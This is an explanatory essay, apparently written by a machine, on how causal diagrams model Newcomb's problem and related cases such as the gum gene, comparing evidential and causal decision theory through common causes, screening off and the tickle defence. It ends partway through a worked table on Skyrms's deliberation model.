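# Causal diagrams of a decision and its simulation or prediction

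## Newcomb's problem and how to read a causal diagram

In a causal diagram, each node stands for a variable, and each arrow stands for a direct causal influence of one variable on another. Epidemiologists and economists use these diagrams to distinguish causes from correlations. Decision theorists, who study how an agent ought to choose, use them for unusual problems in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice, or a copy of the agent has already made it, and the payoff depends on that prediction or the copy's choice.

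In such problems the choice and the prediction agree far more often than they would by chance. The choice did not cause the prediction, which came first, and the prediction did not cause the choice, because the agent has not seen it. Something else must link them. Theorists disagree about what it is, and the answer bears on what the agent should do.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, introduced it to philosophers.

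### The two boxes

An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already studied her and forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nothing she does now can change what is inside. Nozick required only that she be almost certain the forecast is right. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the accuracy at 99% for both one-boxers and two-boxers.

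| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. Philosophers call this dominance, and it is the main argument for taking both. The argument for taking one is that people who do so have nearly always left with $1 million, while people who take both have nearly always left with $1,000. Professional philosophers were divided in a 2020 survey, with 39% choosing two boxes and 31% choosing one.

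Each camp has a general rule behind its answer. Under both rules the agent maximises expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each one is. The rules differ over which probabilities to use. Write A for the act, x for an outcome and u(x) for its utility (here, simply dollars). Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome given the news that the agent performs the act:

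E[U | A = a] = Σₓ u(x) · Pr(x | A = a)

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability of each outcome if something sets the act from outside, which the symbol "do" expresses:

E[U | do(A = a)] = Σₓ u(x) · Pr(x | do(A = a))

Under EDT, taking one box is evidence that makes it 99% probable that the million is there, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, the probability is only 1%, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box. Under CDT, the contents of the box do not depend on the act, so the same probability p that the box is full applies to both acts. Minding Our Way's *An introduction to Newcomblike problems* gives the expected values as $1,000,000p for one box and $1,000,000p + $1,000 for two. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is.

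The two kinds of probability also differ in ordinary cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the second will too, but the first toss does not affect the second. In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished an act's "value", which measures how welcome the news of the act would be, from its "utility", which measures how well the act would serve the agent's goals. They sided with CDT by taking the second to be the genuine expected utility.

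### Nodes, arrows and interventions

To calculate with "do", one needs to know which variables depend causally on which, and a diagram holds that information. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the version most decision theorists now use. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, explains it with a sidewalk. The season influences how likely it is to rain and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and sprinkler both influence whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery:

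- season → rain → wetness → slipperiness
- season → sprinkler → wetness

Whether an influence counts as "direct" depends on which variables the diagram includes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), one variable may be a direct cause of another in one diagram and an indirect cause in a fuller diagram that includes a variable between them. No chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point. Omitting an arrow is also a causal claim, so a diagram with no arrow from season to wetness implies that the season affects the sidewalk only through the rain and the sprinkler.

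Such a claim can be wrong, and the Markov condition makes it testable. The condition requires that each variable, given its direct causes, be independent of everything it does not influence. For example, someone who knows that it is not raining and that the sprinkler is on cannot learn anything more about whether the sidewalk is wet by checking the calendar.

The condition also simplifies the arithmetic. The probability of a complete situation is a product with one factor per node, which is the probability of that node's value given its direct causes. Yudkowsky supposes a 25% chance that it is summer, an 80% chance of no rain in summer, a 30% chance that the sprinkler is on in summer, a 99% chance that the sidewalk is damp with the sprinkler on and no rain, and an 80% chance that a damp sidewalk is treacherous. Multiplying the five gives the whole combination a probability of about 4.8%.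 A longer formula, in which each variable depends on all the earlier ones, is true of any probabilities. The diagram's formula is shorter because it drops some of those dependences, and it gives wrong answers if one of the dropped dependences is real.

A common cause is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, uses the stock example of an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but a gene inclines people to smoke and also gives them cancer. Smokers in that world get cancer more often than non-smokers. Among people with the gene, however, smokers and non-smokers get it equally often, and the same is true among people without it:

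Pr(cancer | gene, smoking) = Pr(cancer | gene, no smoking)

The gene therefore *screens off* smoking from cancer, meaning that once we know whether a person has the gene, we learn nothing more about the cancer from knowing that the person smokes. If no test for the gene exists, the gene is a *latent node*, a variable that researchers don't observe but infer from other variables, such as the pattern of smoking and disease.

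A collider is the reverse arrangement, a variable, such as wetness, with two arrows running into it. Within a single season, rain and sprinkler are independent, but someone who sees a wet sidewalk and no rain will conclude that the sprinkler is probably on. Observing a common effect therefore creates a correlation, whereas observing a common cause removes one. This means that the rule "hold everything known fixed" can mislead, and that the direction of the arrows matters even to someone who only observes.

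The last notion is intervention: setting a variable from outside, which deletes the arrows into it. Pour a bucket of water on the sidewalk. The sidewalk is now wet for a reason that has nothing to do with rain or sprinkler, so the arrows from those two nodes disappear, and with them one factor of the product:

Pr(season, rain, sprinkler, slipperiness | do(wet)) = Pr(season) · Pr(rain | season) · Pr(sprinkler | season) · Pr(slipperiness | wet)

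Wetting the sidewalk makes it more likely to be slippery but doesn't change the chance of rain, whereas someone who merely *finds* the sidewalk wet should raise their estimate of rain. The intervention leaves the other causal links unchanged, which matters for the definition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a gas grill, a cook who pours kerosene on the grill and lights it overrides the usual link from gas to flame, but the flame still cooks the meat in the normal way.

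The difference between finding and setting is the difference between the two formulas for expected utility. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of the quarrel between EDT and CDT was misplaced, because it depends on whether one conditions on an event or on an action that brings the event about. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* takes up one of their conclusions, that causal decision theory should be understood in terms of interventions. Vassend works with the same version of the theory, sometimes called interventionist decision theory.

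### Two dice rolls and one envelope

Yudkowsky gives a worked example of what goes wrong when a causal diagram leaves out a common cause. The example involves no predictor or choice, which makes it easier to see how the omission causes the error.

Someone rolls a six-sided die, writes the result on two slips of paper, seals each in an envelope, and sends one to Outer Mongolia and the other to Neptune. At each place, an assistant will roll another die, open the envelope, and announce the sum of the two numbers. These two rolls happen so close together in time that light could not travel from one to the other, so neither roll can influence the other or the sum announced at the other place.

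A first attempt at a diagram takes each place separately. In Mongolia the local die influences the Mongolian sum, and on Neptune the local die influences the Neptunian sum:

- Mongolian die → Mongolian sum
- Neptunian die → Neptunian sum

An observer who only ever checked one place would never find a mistake. If the Mongolian die shows 5, the sum is equally likely to be anything from 6 to 11, since the number in the envelope could be anything from 1 to 6. The same goes for Neptune.

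The diagram gets the joint probabilities of the two sums wrong. No path of arrows connects its two halves, so by the Markov condition it implies that the sums are independent. A sum of 10 has a probability of 3/36, or 1/12, and so does a sum of 4. The diagram therefore gives a probability of 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/144 to 10 in Mongolia and 4 on Neptune. The true probability is zero, because a die adds at most 6, so a sum of 10 requires at least a 4 in the envelope, which makes the Neptunian sum at least 5. Anyone who trusted the diagram would think $1 a fair price for a ticket that pays $144 on that combination, even though the ticket can never win.

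In Pearl's formalism, the fault is that the diagram violates the Markov condition, which requires the variables' error terms to be independent of each other. A variable's "error term" represents every influence on it that the diagram leaves out, so it can include any kind of information, not just errors. Here the error terms for the Mongolian sum and the Neptunian sum are both the number in the envelope, so they are not independent.

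One way to own up to this is to join the two sums with a dashed line, which marks an unnamed common cause. That is honest, but it wrecks the arithmetic, because the probability of the whole no longer breaks up into one factor per node. The better repair is to give the envelope a node of its own:

- envelope → Mongolian sum ← Mongolian die
- envelope → Neptunian sum ← Neptunian die

The impossible combination now has a probability of zero. To calculate this, we multiply the chance of a Mongolian 10 by the chance of a Neptunian 4 for each of the six numbers the envelope might contain. The first chance is zero if the envelope holds 3 or less, and the second is zero if it holds 4 or more, so all six products are zero.

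The repaired diagram also gives the right answer about what happens when someone opens the envelope. The probabilities for a few Neptunian sums, depending on what an observer has learned, are these:

| Neptunian sum | Nothing learned | Mongolian sum is 10 | Envelope holds 5 | Envelope holds 5 and Mongolian sum is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
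| 12 | 1/36 | 1/18 | 0 | 0 |

With the envelope closed, learning that the Mongolian sum is 10 makes a sum of 10 on Neptune twice as likely and a sum of 4 impossible. With the envelope open, learning the Mongolian sum changes nothing, and the last two columns agree in every row. The envelope screens off one sum from the other because, once an observer knows that the envelope holds 5, a Mongolian sum of 10 reveals only that the Mongolian die came up 5, and that die has no connection with Neptune.

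Each sum in the example is also a collider, because it depends on both the envelope and the local die. The Mongolian die alone gives no evidence about the Neptunian sum. But an observer who knows that the Mongolian sum is 10 and then sees a 6 on that die can infer that the envelope contains a 4, so the Neptunian sum is between 5 and 10.

None of this involves any influence travelling between the planets. Yudkowsky compares it to a matched pair of socks. Send one to Proxima Centauri, look at the other, see that it is black, and you know at once the colour of the distant one. Only your opinion of the distant sock has changed. But he insists that such a correlation needs an explanation. If two coins in widely separated places produced the same thousand flips in the same order, no one would accept that this was just an unexplained correlation. Either one coin affects the other, or some third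 thing affects both. (Selection on a collider is another possibility: the coins would also match if somebody had thrown away all the pairs that didn't. A good record for a predictor might be suspect on the same grounds, but the statement of Newcomb's problem rules this out by making the prediction reliable for the agent herself.)

### The missing node in Newcomb's problem

The payoff in Newcomb's problem depends on the act and on the contents of the opaque box, and the contents depend on the prediction. A diagram with those arrows and no others looks like this:

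act → payoff ← contents of the box ← prediction

This diagram has the same fault as the first dice diagram. The act and the prediction are connected only through the payoff, which is a collider, so the Markov condition implies that they are independent. Suppose that half of all agents take one box and that the predictor is right 99% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. The prediction and the act then match in 99% of cases, but the diagram implies that they should match in only half.

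MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, consider an arrow in each direction between the act and the prediction and find neither causal. The prediction does not result from the act, and changing the prediction would not change the act. One may still draw an arrow from act to prediction to record that the two correlate, which is enough for the EDT formula. The arrow is unsuitable for CDT, because do(act) would then change a prediction that the predictor has already made.

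So MacDermott and colleagues add a node with an arrow to each, the agent's "predisposition" to take one box or two. Others draw the same shape and label the node differently. Yudkowsky has the predictor read the agent's state of mind at 7 a.m., an hour before she chooses. Minding Our Way has a node for "You (yesterday)", with one arrow to the predictor and another to "You (today)". In each case the skeleton is

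- common cause → act → payoff
- common cause → prediction → contents of the box → payoff

This one diagram yields both answers. Conditioning on the act leaves every arrow in place, so the agent can reason from her act back to the common cause, and from there forward to the prediction, and this makes one-boxing good news. The intervention do(act) deletes the arrow from the common cause to the act. The prediction keeps whatever probability it had, and two boxes win by $1,000. (Some theorists reply that the act is the wrong node to intervene on, a dispute that arises only once the diagram is in place.)

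The diagram does not yet explain what the common cause is. The cause was clear in the dice example, where somebody wrote the number down and posted it, but "predisposition" and "state of mind" are little more than labels. Candidates include the physical state of the agent's brain, her motives, and the decision itself. Yudkowsky argues for a latent node that stands for the output of an abstract computation.

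The choice among them affects the verdict, because some are easier to observe than others. Suppose the agent could fully observe the common cause before choosing, and both acts still had some probability given what she observed. Her act would then give her no further evidence about the prediction. The million would be equally probable whether she took one box or two, so EDT would tell her to take both, as CDT does. If she cannot observe the common cause, or if some of the correlation remains after she observes it, the argument for taking one box still holds. We therefore need to know what the common cause of the act and the prediction is, and what happens to their correlation when the agent observes it.

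## When observing a shared physical cause removes the correlation

The most concrete candidate for the common cause is the physical state of the agent's brain. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem* (edited by Arif Ahmed), describes a version of the problem in which the predictor scanned the agent's brain several years before the choice. The connection between the choice and the prediction has an ordinary physical explanation, because the scanned brain developed into the brain the agent now chooses with.

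The purely physical diagram is:

- state at the scan → act → payoff
- state at the scan → scan → prediction → contents of the box → payoff

Each node is a physical event or condition, and each arrow is a process that takes time. The branches from the state at the scan to the act and to the prediction meet again only at the payoff, which is a collider. The Markov condition therefore implies that someone who knows the state at the scan learns nothing more about the prediction by watching the act.

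### Reichenbach's principle

Hans Reichenbach gave the general reason for drawing a diagram of this shape in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. In one of his examples, which Hofer-Szabó quotes in *The Common Cause Principle*, both lamps in a room suddenly go out. Two bulbs could burn out at the same moment by chance, but a blown fuse is a better explanation. More generally, according to Reichenbach's common cause principle, if two events occur together more often than they would if they were independent, and neither causes the other, then they have an earlier common cause that screens off one from the other, meaning that the events are uncorrelated given that cause.

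The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives four conditions that a common cause C of the events A and B must meet:

- Pr(A and B | C) = Pr(A | C) · Pr(B | C)
- Pr(A and B | not C) = Pr(A | not C) · Pr(B | not C)
- Pr(A | C) > Pr(A | not C)
- Pr(B | C) > Pr(B | not C)

The two equations express screening off, and the two inequalities require that C make each event more likely. Together they imply that A and B correlate, and a little algebra gives the size of the excess over chance:

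Pr(A and B) − Pr(A) · Pr(B) = Pr(C) · Pr(not C) · [Pr(A | C) − Pr(A | not C)] · [Pr(B | C) − Pr(B | not C)]

Reichenbach also imagined a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on others. Each is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 0.17 × 0.17 = 2.89% of nights. The formula gives an additional 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 4.41% from the shared food, so both are ill on 7.3% of nights.

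San Pedro and Suárez (2008), in *The Principle of Common Cause and Indeterminism*, separate the claim that an improbable coincidence has a common cause from the claim that this cause screens off its effects. The two are often attributed together to Reichenbach. Suppes and Zanotti, in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, make screening off their main test of a causal explanation. When the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan, the scanned brain state is a common cause of the act and the prediction. EDT's advice depends on whether that state also screens off the act from the prediction. Ellery Eells once defended EDT by assuming that common causes screen off their effects, but Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, later offered a defence without that assumption.

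A common cause can fail to screen off its effects from each other if it works by chance and the chance outcomes are linked. Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process makes a useful chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant exactly when it makes the chemical. Given that the process has run, the probability of getting both is 0.8, whereas screening off would require 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. A better example may be one that San Pedro and Suárez discuss, in which an atom emits two particles after a collision, each at one of two possible angles. Conservation of momentum forces the two angles to match. If the collision leaves the choice of angle to chance, someone who knows everything about the collision can still learn one particle's angle by observing the other particle.

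A Newcomb agent could be in a similar position. Suppose an observer knows only the state of her brain on Monday, a chance event in her brain settles her inclination on Tuesday, and the scan takes place on Wednesday. Monday's state is a cause of both the act and the prediction, but observing it does not remove their correlation, because both also depend on Tuesday's event. Observing her brain state at the moment of the scan does remove it, because from then on noise in her brain and noise in the scanner are separate processes with no ordinary source of correlation.

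Some correlations have no common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Elliott Sober's example of sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London, which have both risen for centuries. High values of one go with high values of the other only because both occur in recent years. A predictor's record could mislead in the same way if one-boxing became more common over the years while the predictor, for unrelated reasons, forecast it more and more often. The statement of Newcomb's problem rules this out, as it rules out selection on a collider.

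### A noisy brain and a noisy scan

Suppose the agent's state at the scan leans towards one box or towards two, each with probability 1/2. Her act and the prediction each match the lean 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both match the lean (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both differ from it (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which is 82% of the time.

An agent who does not know her state can treat her act as evidence about it. If she takes one box, the probability that her state leans towards one box rises from 50% to 90%, and the probability that the opaque box is full rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The expected value of one-boxing under EDT is therefore 0.82 × $1,000,000 = $820,000. If she takes both boxes, the probability that the opaque box is full falls to 18%, and the expected value is 0.18 × $1,001,000 + 0.82 × $1,000 = $181,000.

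Now suppose that someone tells her, before she chooses, that her state leans towards taking one box. The box is then full with probability 90%. Taking both boxes does not lower that probability, because a departure from the lean would be an error independent of any error in the scan. Taking one box has an expected value of $900,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000.

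| What the agent knows | EDT's value for one box | EDT's value for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her state | $820,000 | $181,000 |
| Her state leans towards one box | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Her state leans towards two boxes | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Once she knows the state, EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes by a margin of $1,000, whichever way the state leans. An agent who always follows EDT and always sees her state will take both boxes every time, so the assumption that acts follow the lean 90% of the time does not hold for her. The 90% must describe people who have not seen their state, or who often fail to do what their theory recommends. A predictor who knew that she would see her state would also have had to take that into account.

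She could also remove the correlation by reading the scanner's record. The record lies between the state and the prediction, so once she has read it, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction. But the record is not a common cause, because it never influenced her act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns that a variable may meet all of Reichenbach's conditions without being a common cause. So finding something that screens off the act from the prediction is not enough to identify what links them.

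### Why accurate prediction leaves little noise

A predictor who is right 82% of the time is much worse than the one in the usual statement of the problem, who is right 99% of the time. Let *a* be the probability with which the act and the prediction each follow the state. They agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Setting this equal to 0.99 and solving for *a* gives

a = (1 + √0.98) / 2 ≈ 0.995

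The state must therefore determine the act and the prediction about 99.5% of the time each. Dividing the errors unevenly makes little difference. Even if the prediction always followed the state, the act would have to follow the state 99% of the time.

If the prediction always matches the decision, any shared state that makes the two independent must determine both. Suppose that in a given state the agent takes one box with probability *a* and the predictor forecasts one box with probability *b*. If the choice and the forecast are independent in that state, they disagree with probability a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b, which is zero only if *a* and *b* are both 1 or both 0. Suppes's *Some Remarks on Hidden Variables and the EPR Paradox* gives the corresponding result for pairs of particles whose measured spins are always opposite. Suppes and Zanotti had shown in 1976 that any hidden variable that makes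 two such measurements independent must also fix the result of each.

The argument that an EDT agent who observes the common cause should take both boxes needs some noise between the state and the act, and there is less noise the better the predictor is. With the 99% predictor, an agent who knows that her state leans towards one box values taking one box at about $995,000 and taking both at about $996,000, so EDT still recommends taking both. But agents in that state take both boxes only about once in 200 times. With a perfect predictor they never do, so EDT's formula includes the probability of a full box given an act that has probability zero, which is undefined.

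### Four observers

So far the agent has either known which way her state leans or known nothing about it. In general, whether the correlation disappears depends on how much of the state an observer sees, whether the process is noisy, and how much the observer can work out.

Someone who sees the whole state of a noisy process is in the same position as the agent who has learned which way she leans. The remaining noise affects the act and the prediction separately, so the two are no longer correlated. In the dice example, the two sums became independent in the same way once someone opened the envelope.

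Seeing part of the state is usually not enough to remove the correlation. Suppose that the agent can see one region of her brain, whose activity matches the overall lean in 80% of people and gives no other relevant information. In her case, it indicates a lean towards one box. If she then takes one box, the probability that her whole state leans that way rises from 80% to about 97%. If she takes both, it falls to about 31%. With the 82% predictor, the probability of a full box is about 88% if she takes one box and 35% if she takes both. Under EDT, taking one box therefore still has the higher expected value, at about $878,000 compared with about $347,000 for taking both.

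She would need to be almost certain which way her state leans before EDT's recommendation changed. The million is a thousand times the guaranteed $1,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing as long as it makes a full box more probable by over 0.1 percentage points. With the 82% predictor, she would have to be about 99.986% sure that her state leans towards one box before EDT recommended taking both. With the 99% predictor, she would have to be about 99.9995% sure, because her act is then much stronger evidence about her state.

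According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when a common cause can take many values, a coarse description that groups several values together generally will not screen off its effects from each other, even if each exact value does. And if the effects have two common causes, knowing one leaves the correlation due to the other. Papineau's version of Reichenbach's principle covers these remaining correlations. It holds that if two quantities are still correlated after controlling for everything in some set, they must have a further causal link.

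Without the noise, the state determines both the act and the prediction. An observer who knows the entire state and has unlimited time and memory can work out both in advance. Each possible result then has a probability of 1 or 0 for her, so independence holds trivially, since 1 = 1 × 1. She learns nothing about the prediction from seeing the act because she already knows the prediction.

Another observer has the same complete information but cannot finish the calculation. She has a map of every neuron and knows that the predictor worked from an identical map, but she does not know whether the result is one box or two. The physical diagram is the same for her as for the observer with unlimited time. Both have observed the only common cause in it, so the Markov condition implies that neither can learn anything more about the prediction from the act. It is far from obvious that this is right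 for someone who has not worked out what the map implies.

### Programs as causes

A version of the Markov condition that doesn't use probabilities lets us state the difficulty more precisely. In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) wanted to infer causes from single objects, such as two suspiciously similar texts, instead of from repeated samples. Their approach suits a deterministic process that runs only once.

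They measure information by Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the string x, and K(x | z) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it has z as an input. The information that x and y share, given z, is the amount saved by describing them together:

I(x : y | z) = K(x | z) + K(y | z) − K(x, y | z)

These equations hold only up to a constant that does not depend on the strings. If the shared information is close to zero, x and y count as independent given z. The algorithmic Markov condition requires that each string, given the shortest description of its direct causes, share no information with the strings it does not influence. Janzing and Schölkopf derive the condition from a model in which a short program computes each string from its direct causes and an extra input, and the extra inputs are independent of one another.

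*Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) restates the condition as a requirement that the complexity of all the strings together equal the sum of each string's complexity given its direct causes. This is the counterpart of the product formula for probabilities. The paper also notes that the condition alone cannot distinguish diagrams that imply the same independences, such as a common cause and a chain, because shared information is symmetrical.

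On this measure, a long match between two strings does not by itself show a causal link. Janzing and Schölkopf imagine two people who each write down the same 1,000 binary digits, which turn out to be those of π. A short program can print these digits, so the strings contain little information to share, and the two people could easily have produced them without conferring. But if two objects arise from their causes by the same complex rule, Janzing and Schölkopf add a further causal link to explain why the rules are alike. An agent's brain and a detailed simulation of it would be such a pair. On this reasoning, the diagram should include the program they both run as a cause of both outputs.

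Let p be that program, with its inputs included, and let x and y be the outputs of the brain and the simulation. Anyone who has p can specify x with the instruction "run p", and the length of that instruction does not depend on what p is. K(x | p) is therefore no more than a constant, and so is K(y | p). The information that x and y share given p cannot exceed the sum of the two, so it is zero up to a constant. Knowing the program screens off one output from the other. (A single choice between one box and two is only one bit, which disappears into the constant, so the argument has force only for longer outputs, such as a record of many choices.)

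This argument does not account for how long the program takes to run. Suppose the shortest program for some million-digit output is 1,000 bits long and takes a century to finish. An observer without the program can shorten her description of the brain's output by about 1,000 bits if she sees the simulation's output. If she already has the program, seeing the simulation's output does not shorten her description. But to learn the last digit, she must still either wait a century or look at the simulation's screen, if the simulation has already finished.

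Janzing and Schölkopf knew they were leaving out running time. They mention "logical depth", Charles Bennett's measure of how many steps it takes to compute a string from its shortest description, as a possible further clue to an object's causal history. They also discuss versions of Kolmogorov complexity that count only programs that finish within a set number of steps and amount of memory. A computer can calculate these versions, unlike the unrestricted kind, but the mathematics is harder, and x may no longer contain as much information about y as y does about x. They left a theory of causal inference based on these versions to future work.

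Their result therefore applies to an observer with unlimited time, but does not settle the case of an observer who has the program and cannot run it to the end. If she can still learn something about the brain's output from the simulation's output, Papineau's form of the principle requires a further link between the two, even though she has already observed every physical cause they share.

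## Whether knowing one's own motives screens off the prediction

An agent rarely has a map of her own neurons, but she usually has some idea of what she wants and believes. If the shared cause affects her act only through these motives, she may not need the map, because once she knows her motives, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction.

Defenders of EDT used this idea in an argument called the tickle defence. They wanted to show that following EDT does not lead to bad choices when an act is merely a symptom of something the agent cannot change. By the same argument, an agent who follows EDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

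### The craving for gum

Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with an invented gene, CGTA. Carriers are prone to fatal throat abscesses and also tend to chew gum. The gum itself protects them, because it kills the bacteria that cause abscesses. The table gives the share of each group that dies of an abscess:

| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

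Gum lowers the risk in both rows. But most chewers have the gene, so chewers as a group die far more often than other people. Philosophers call this kind of case Solomon's problem, after Gibbard and Harper's version about King Solomon. The imaginary smoking gene is another version.

Yudkowsky does not say how common the gene is in each group, so suppose that 90% of chewers have it and 10% of abstainers do. An agent who knows nothing else about herself and applies EDT naively gets these risks:

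- Pr(death | chew) = 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9%
- Pr(death | abstain) = 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8%

She therefore abstains, giving up the gum's protection in exchange for good news about a gene that she has or lacks anyway. Under CDT she would use the same probability of having the gene whether or not she chews. If half of all people have it, her risk is 48.5% with gum and 55% without, so she chews.

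Now suppose that the gene makes people chew by giving them a craving for gum:

- gene → craving → act → death
- gene → death

If all carriers feel the craving and nobody else does, an agent who notices the craving knows she has the gene. Her risk is 89% if she chews and 99% if she doesn't, so EDT now recommends gum. If she feels no craving, the figures are 8% and 11%, and EDT recommends gum again.

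The craving doesn't have to be a perfect sign of the gene. As Vassend notes, it lies on the path from the gene to the act, so conditioning on it removes the correlation just as conditioning on the gene would. Suppose that 90% of people with the craving have the gene, and 10% of people without it:

| What the agent knows | Risk if she chews | Risk if she abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her cravings | 80.9% | 19.8% |
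| She craves gum | 80.9% | 90.2% |
| She does not crave gum | 16.1% | 19.8% |

In the last two rows she is still unsure whether she has the gene, but chewing no longer makes it any more likely.

The online essay *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* objects that the craving changes the problem, because the gene now makes people want gum, when it was supposed to make them choose it. This is a fair complaint about the example, since we cannot tell from the death rates alone how the gene works.

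The essay also says that the study's relevance depends on what its subjects knew. If they had never heard of the gene, an agent who abstains because she has read the statistics is unlike any abstainer in the study, so her abstaining is no sign that she lacks the gene. If they had read the same statistics and reasoned as she does, the study's results are evidence about her too. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if everyone followed CDT, or EDT with the tickle defence, everyone would start chewing gum as soon as the statistics came out. Chewing would then be no evidence of the gene, even to an outside observer.

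### Eells's diagram for Newcomb's problem

An agent wouldn't expect to feel a craving when a predictor puts a million in a box. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) imagines an agent whose little finger tickles exactly when the million is there. But a general defence of EDT needs something that every agent has. Eells proposed the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which he called a "metatickle".

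Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, gives Eells's diagram for Newcomb's problem:

- unknown factor → prediction → contents of the box → payoff
- unknown factor → decision situation → act → payoff

The decision situation consists of the agent's beliefs and desires and the intention they lead to. Eells's argument starts from Reichenbach's principle, which implies that the act and the prediction have a common cause, even if nobody knows what it is. He then assumes that the common cause can make a rational person take one box only by giving her beliefs and desires that make one box the better choice, and that she believes this about herself.

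Suppose she knows her decision situation, and write T for what she knows. By the Markov condition, her act then tells her nothing more about the unknown factor, and so nothing more about the prediction:

Pr(full | one box, T) = Pr(full | two boxes, T) = Pr(full | T)

In Huttegger's example, the predictor fills the box with probability 90% given one-boxing and 10% given two-boxing. Before the agent learns T by introspection, her expected payoff under EDT is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. Once she knows T, the probability of a full box is the same for both acts, so EDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does.

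The conclusion depends on two features of the diagram. The unknown factor has no path to the act that avoids the decision situation, and the agent can observe the decision situation before she acts. (Spohn keeps the decision situation but makes it a direct cause of the prediction, and he concludes that she should take one box.)

Whether the result counts for or against the tickle defence depends on which choice one thinks is right. According to Yudkowsky, most decision theorists at the time favoured taking two boxes and saw the result as support for the defence. He would prefer a theory under which an agent chews the gum and takes one box, and he argues that the two cases differ. Before the predictor makes its forecast, even a follower of CDT would want to bind herself to taking one box, because doing so would cause the predictor to fill that box. She would never have a reason to bind herself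 to avoiding gum. But he rejects applying the defence to gum and not to boxes, because nobody has given a principle for when to use it.

### A tentative choice as evidence

Beliefs change while an agent deliberates, so the defence must specify which beliefs she has to know. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, answered that she acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation. Her act may be evidence about the prediction when she starts deliberating, but by the end her state of mind already contains that evidence.

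Eells (1984), in *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation*, developed a step-by-step version that also covers agents who cannot tell directly what they want. As Sobel (1986) summarises it in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, the agent calculates the value of each act and starts to lean towards one of them. She treats that leaning as new evidence about herself, recalculates, adjusts her leaning, and continues until nothing changes. Eells argued that by then her act would no longer be evidence about anything it does not influence.

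In Newcomb's problem, the agent might begin by leaning towards taking one box. Her leaning suggests that the predictor expected this and that the million is in the opaque box. If the leaning already gives her most of the evidence that the act would have given her, she gains by switching to two boxes. But she then has a new leaning, which suggests that the opaque box is empty, and she must calculate again. Yudkowsky objects that nothing guarantees that this process ends.

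The philosopher Brian Skyrms found that it can end in the wrong place for Eells. Huttegger reconstructs his model. Let y be the agent's probability that she will take both boxes, and let D be the amount by which one-boxing makes a full box more probable:

D = Pr(full | one box) − Pr(full | two boxes)

Under EDT, two-boxing is worth $1,000 − $1,000,000 × D more than one-boxing, so it has the higher value only if D is below 0.1 percentage points. Skyrms assumed that y rises whenever two-boxing has the higher value and falls whenever one-boxing does. To represent Eells's idea, he also assumed that D shrinks smoothly to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act.

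Take D = 3.2 × y × (1 − y) as an illustration. This gives Huttegger's gap of 80 points when she is completely undecided:

| Probability that she takes both boxes | Gap D | Value of two boxes minus value of one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 points | −$799,000 |
| 1% | 3.2 points | −$30,680 |
| about 0.031% | 0.1 points | $0 |
| 0.01% | 0.03 points | +$680 |

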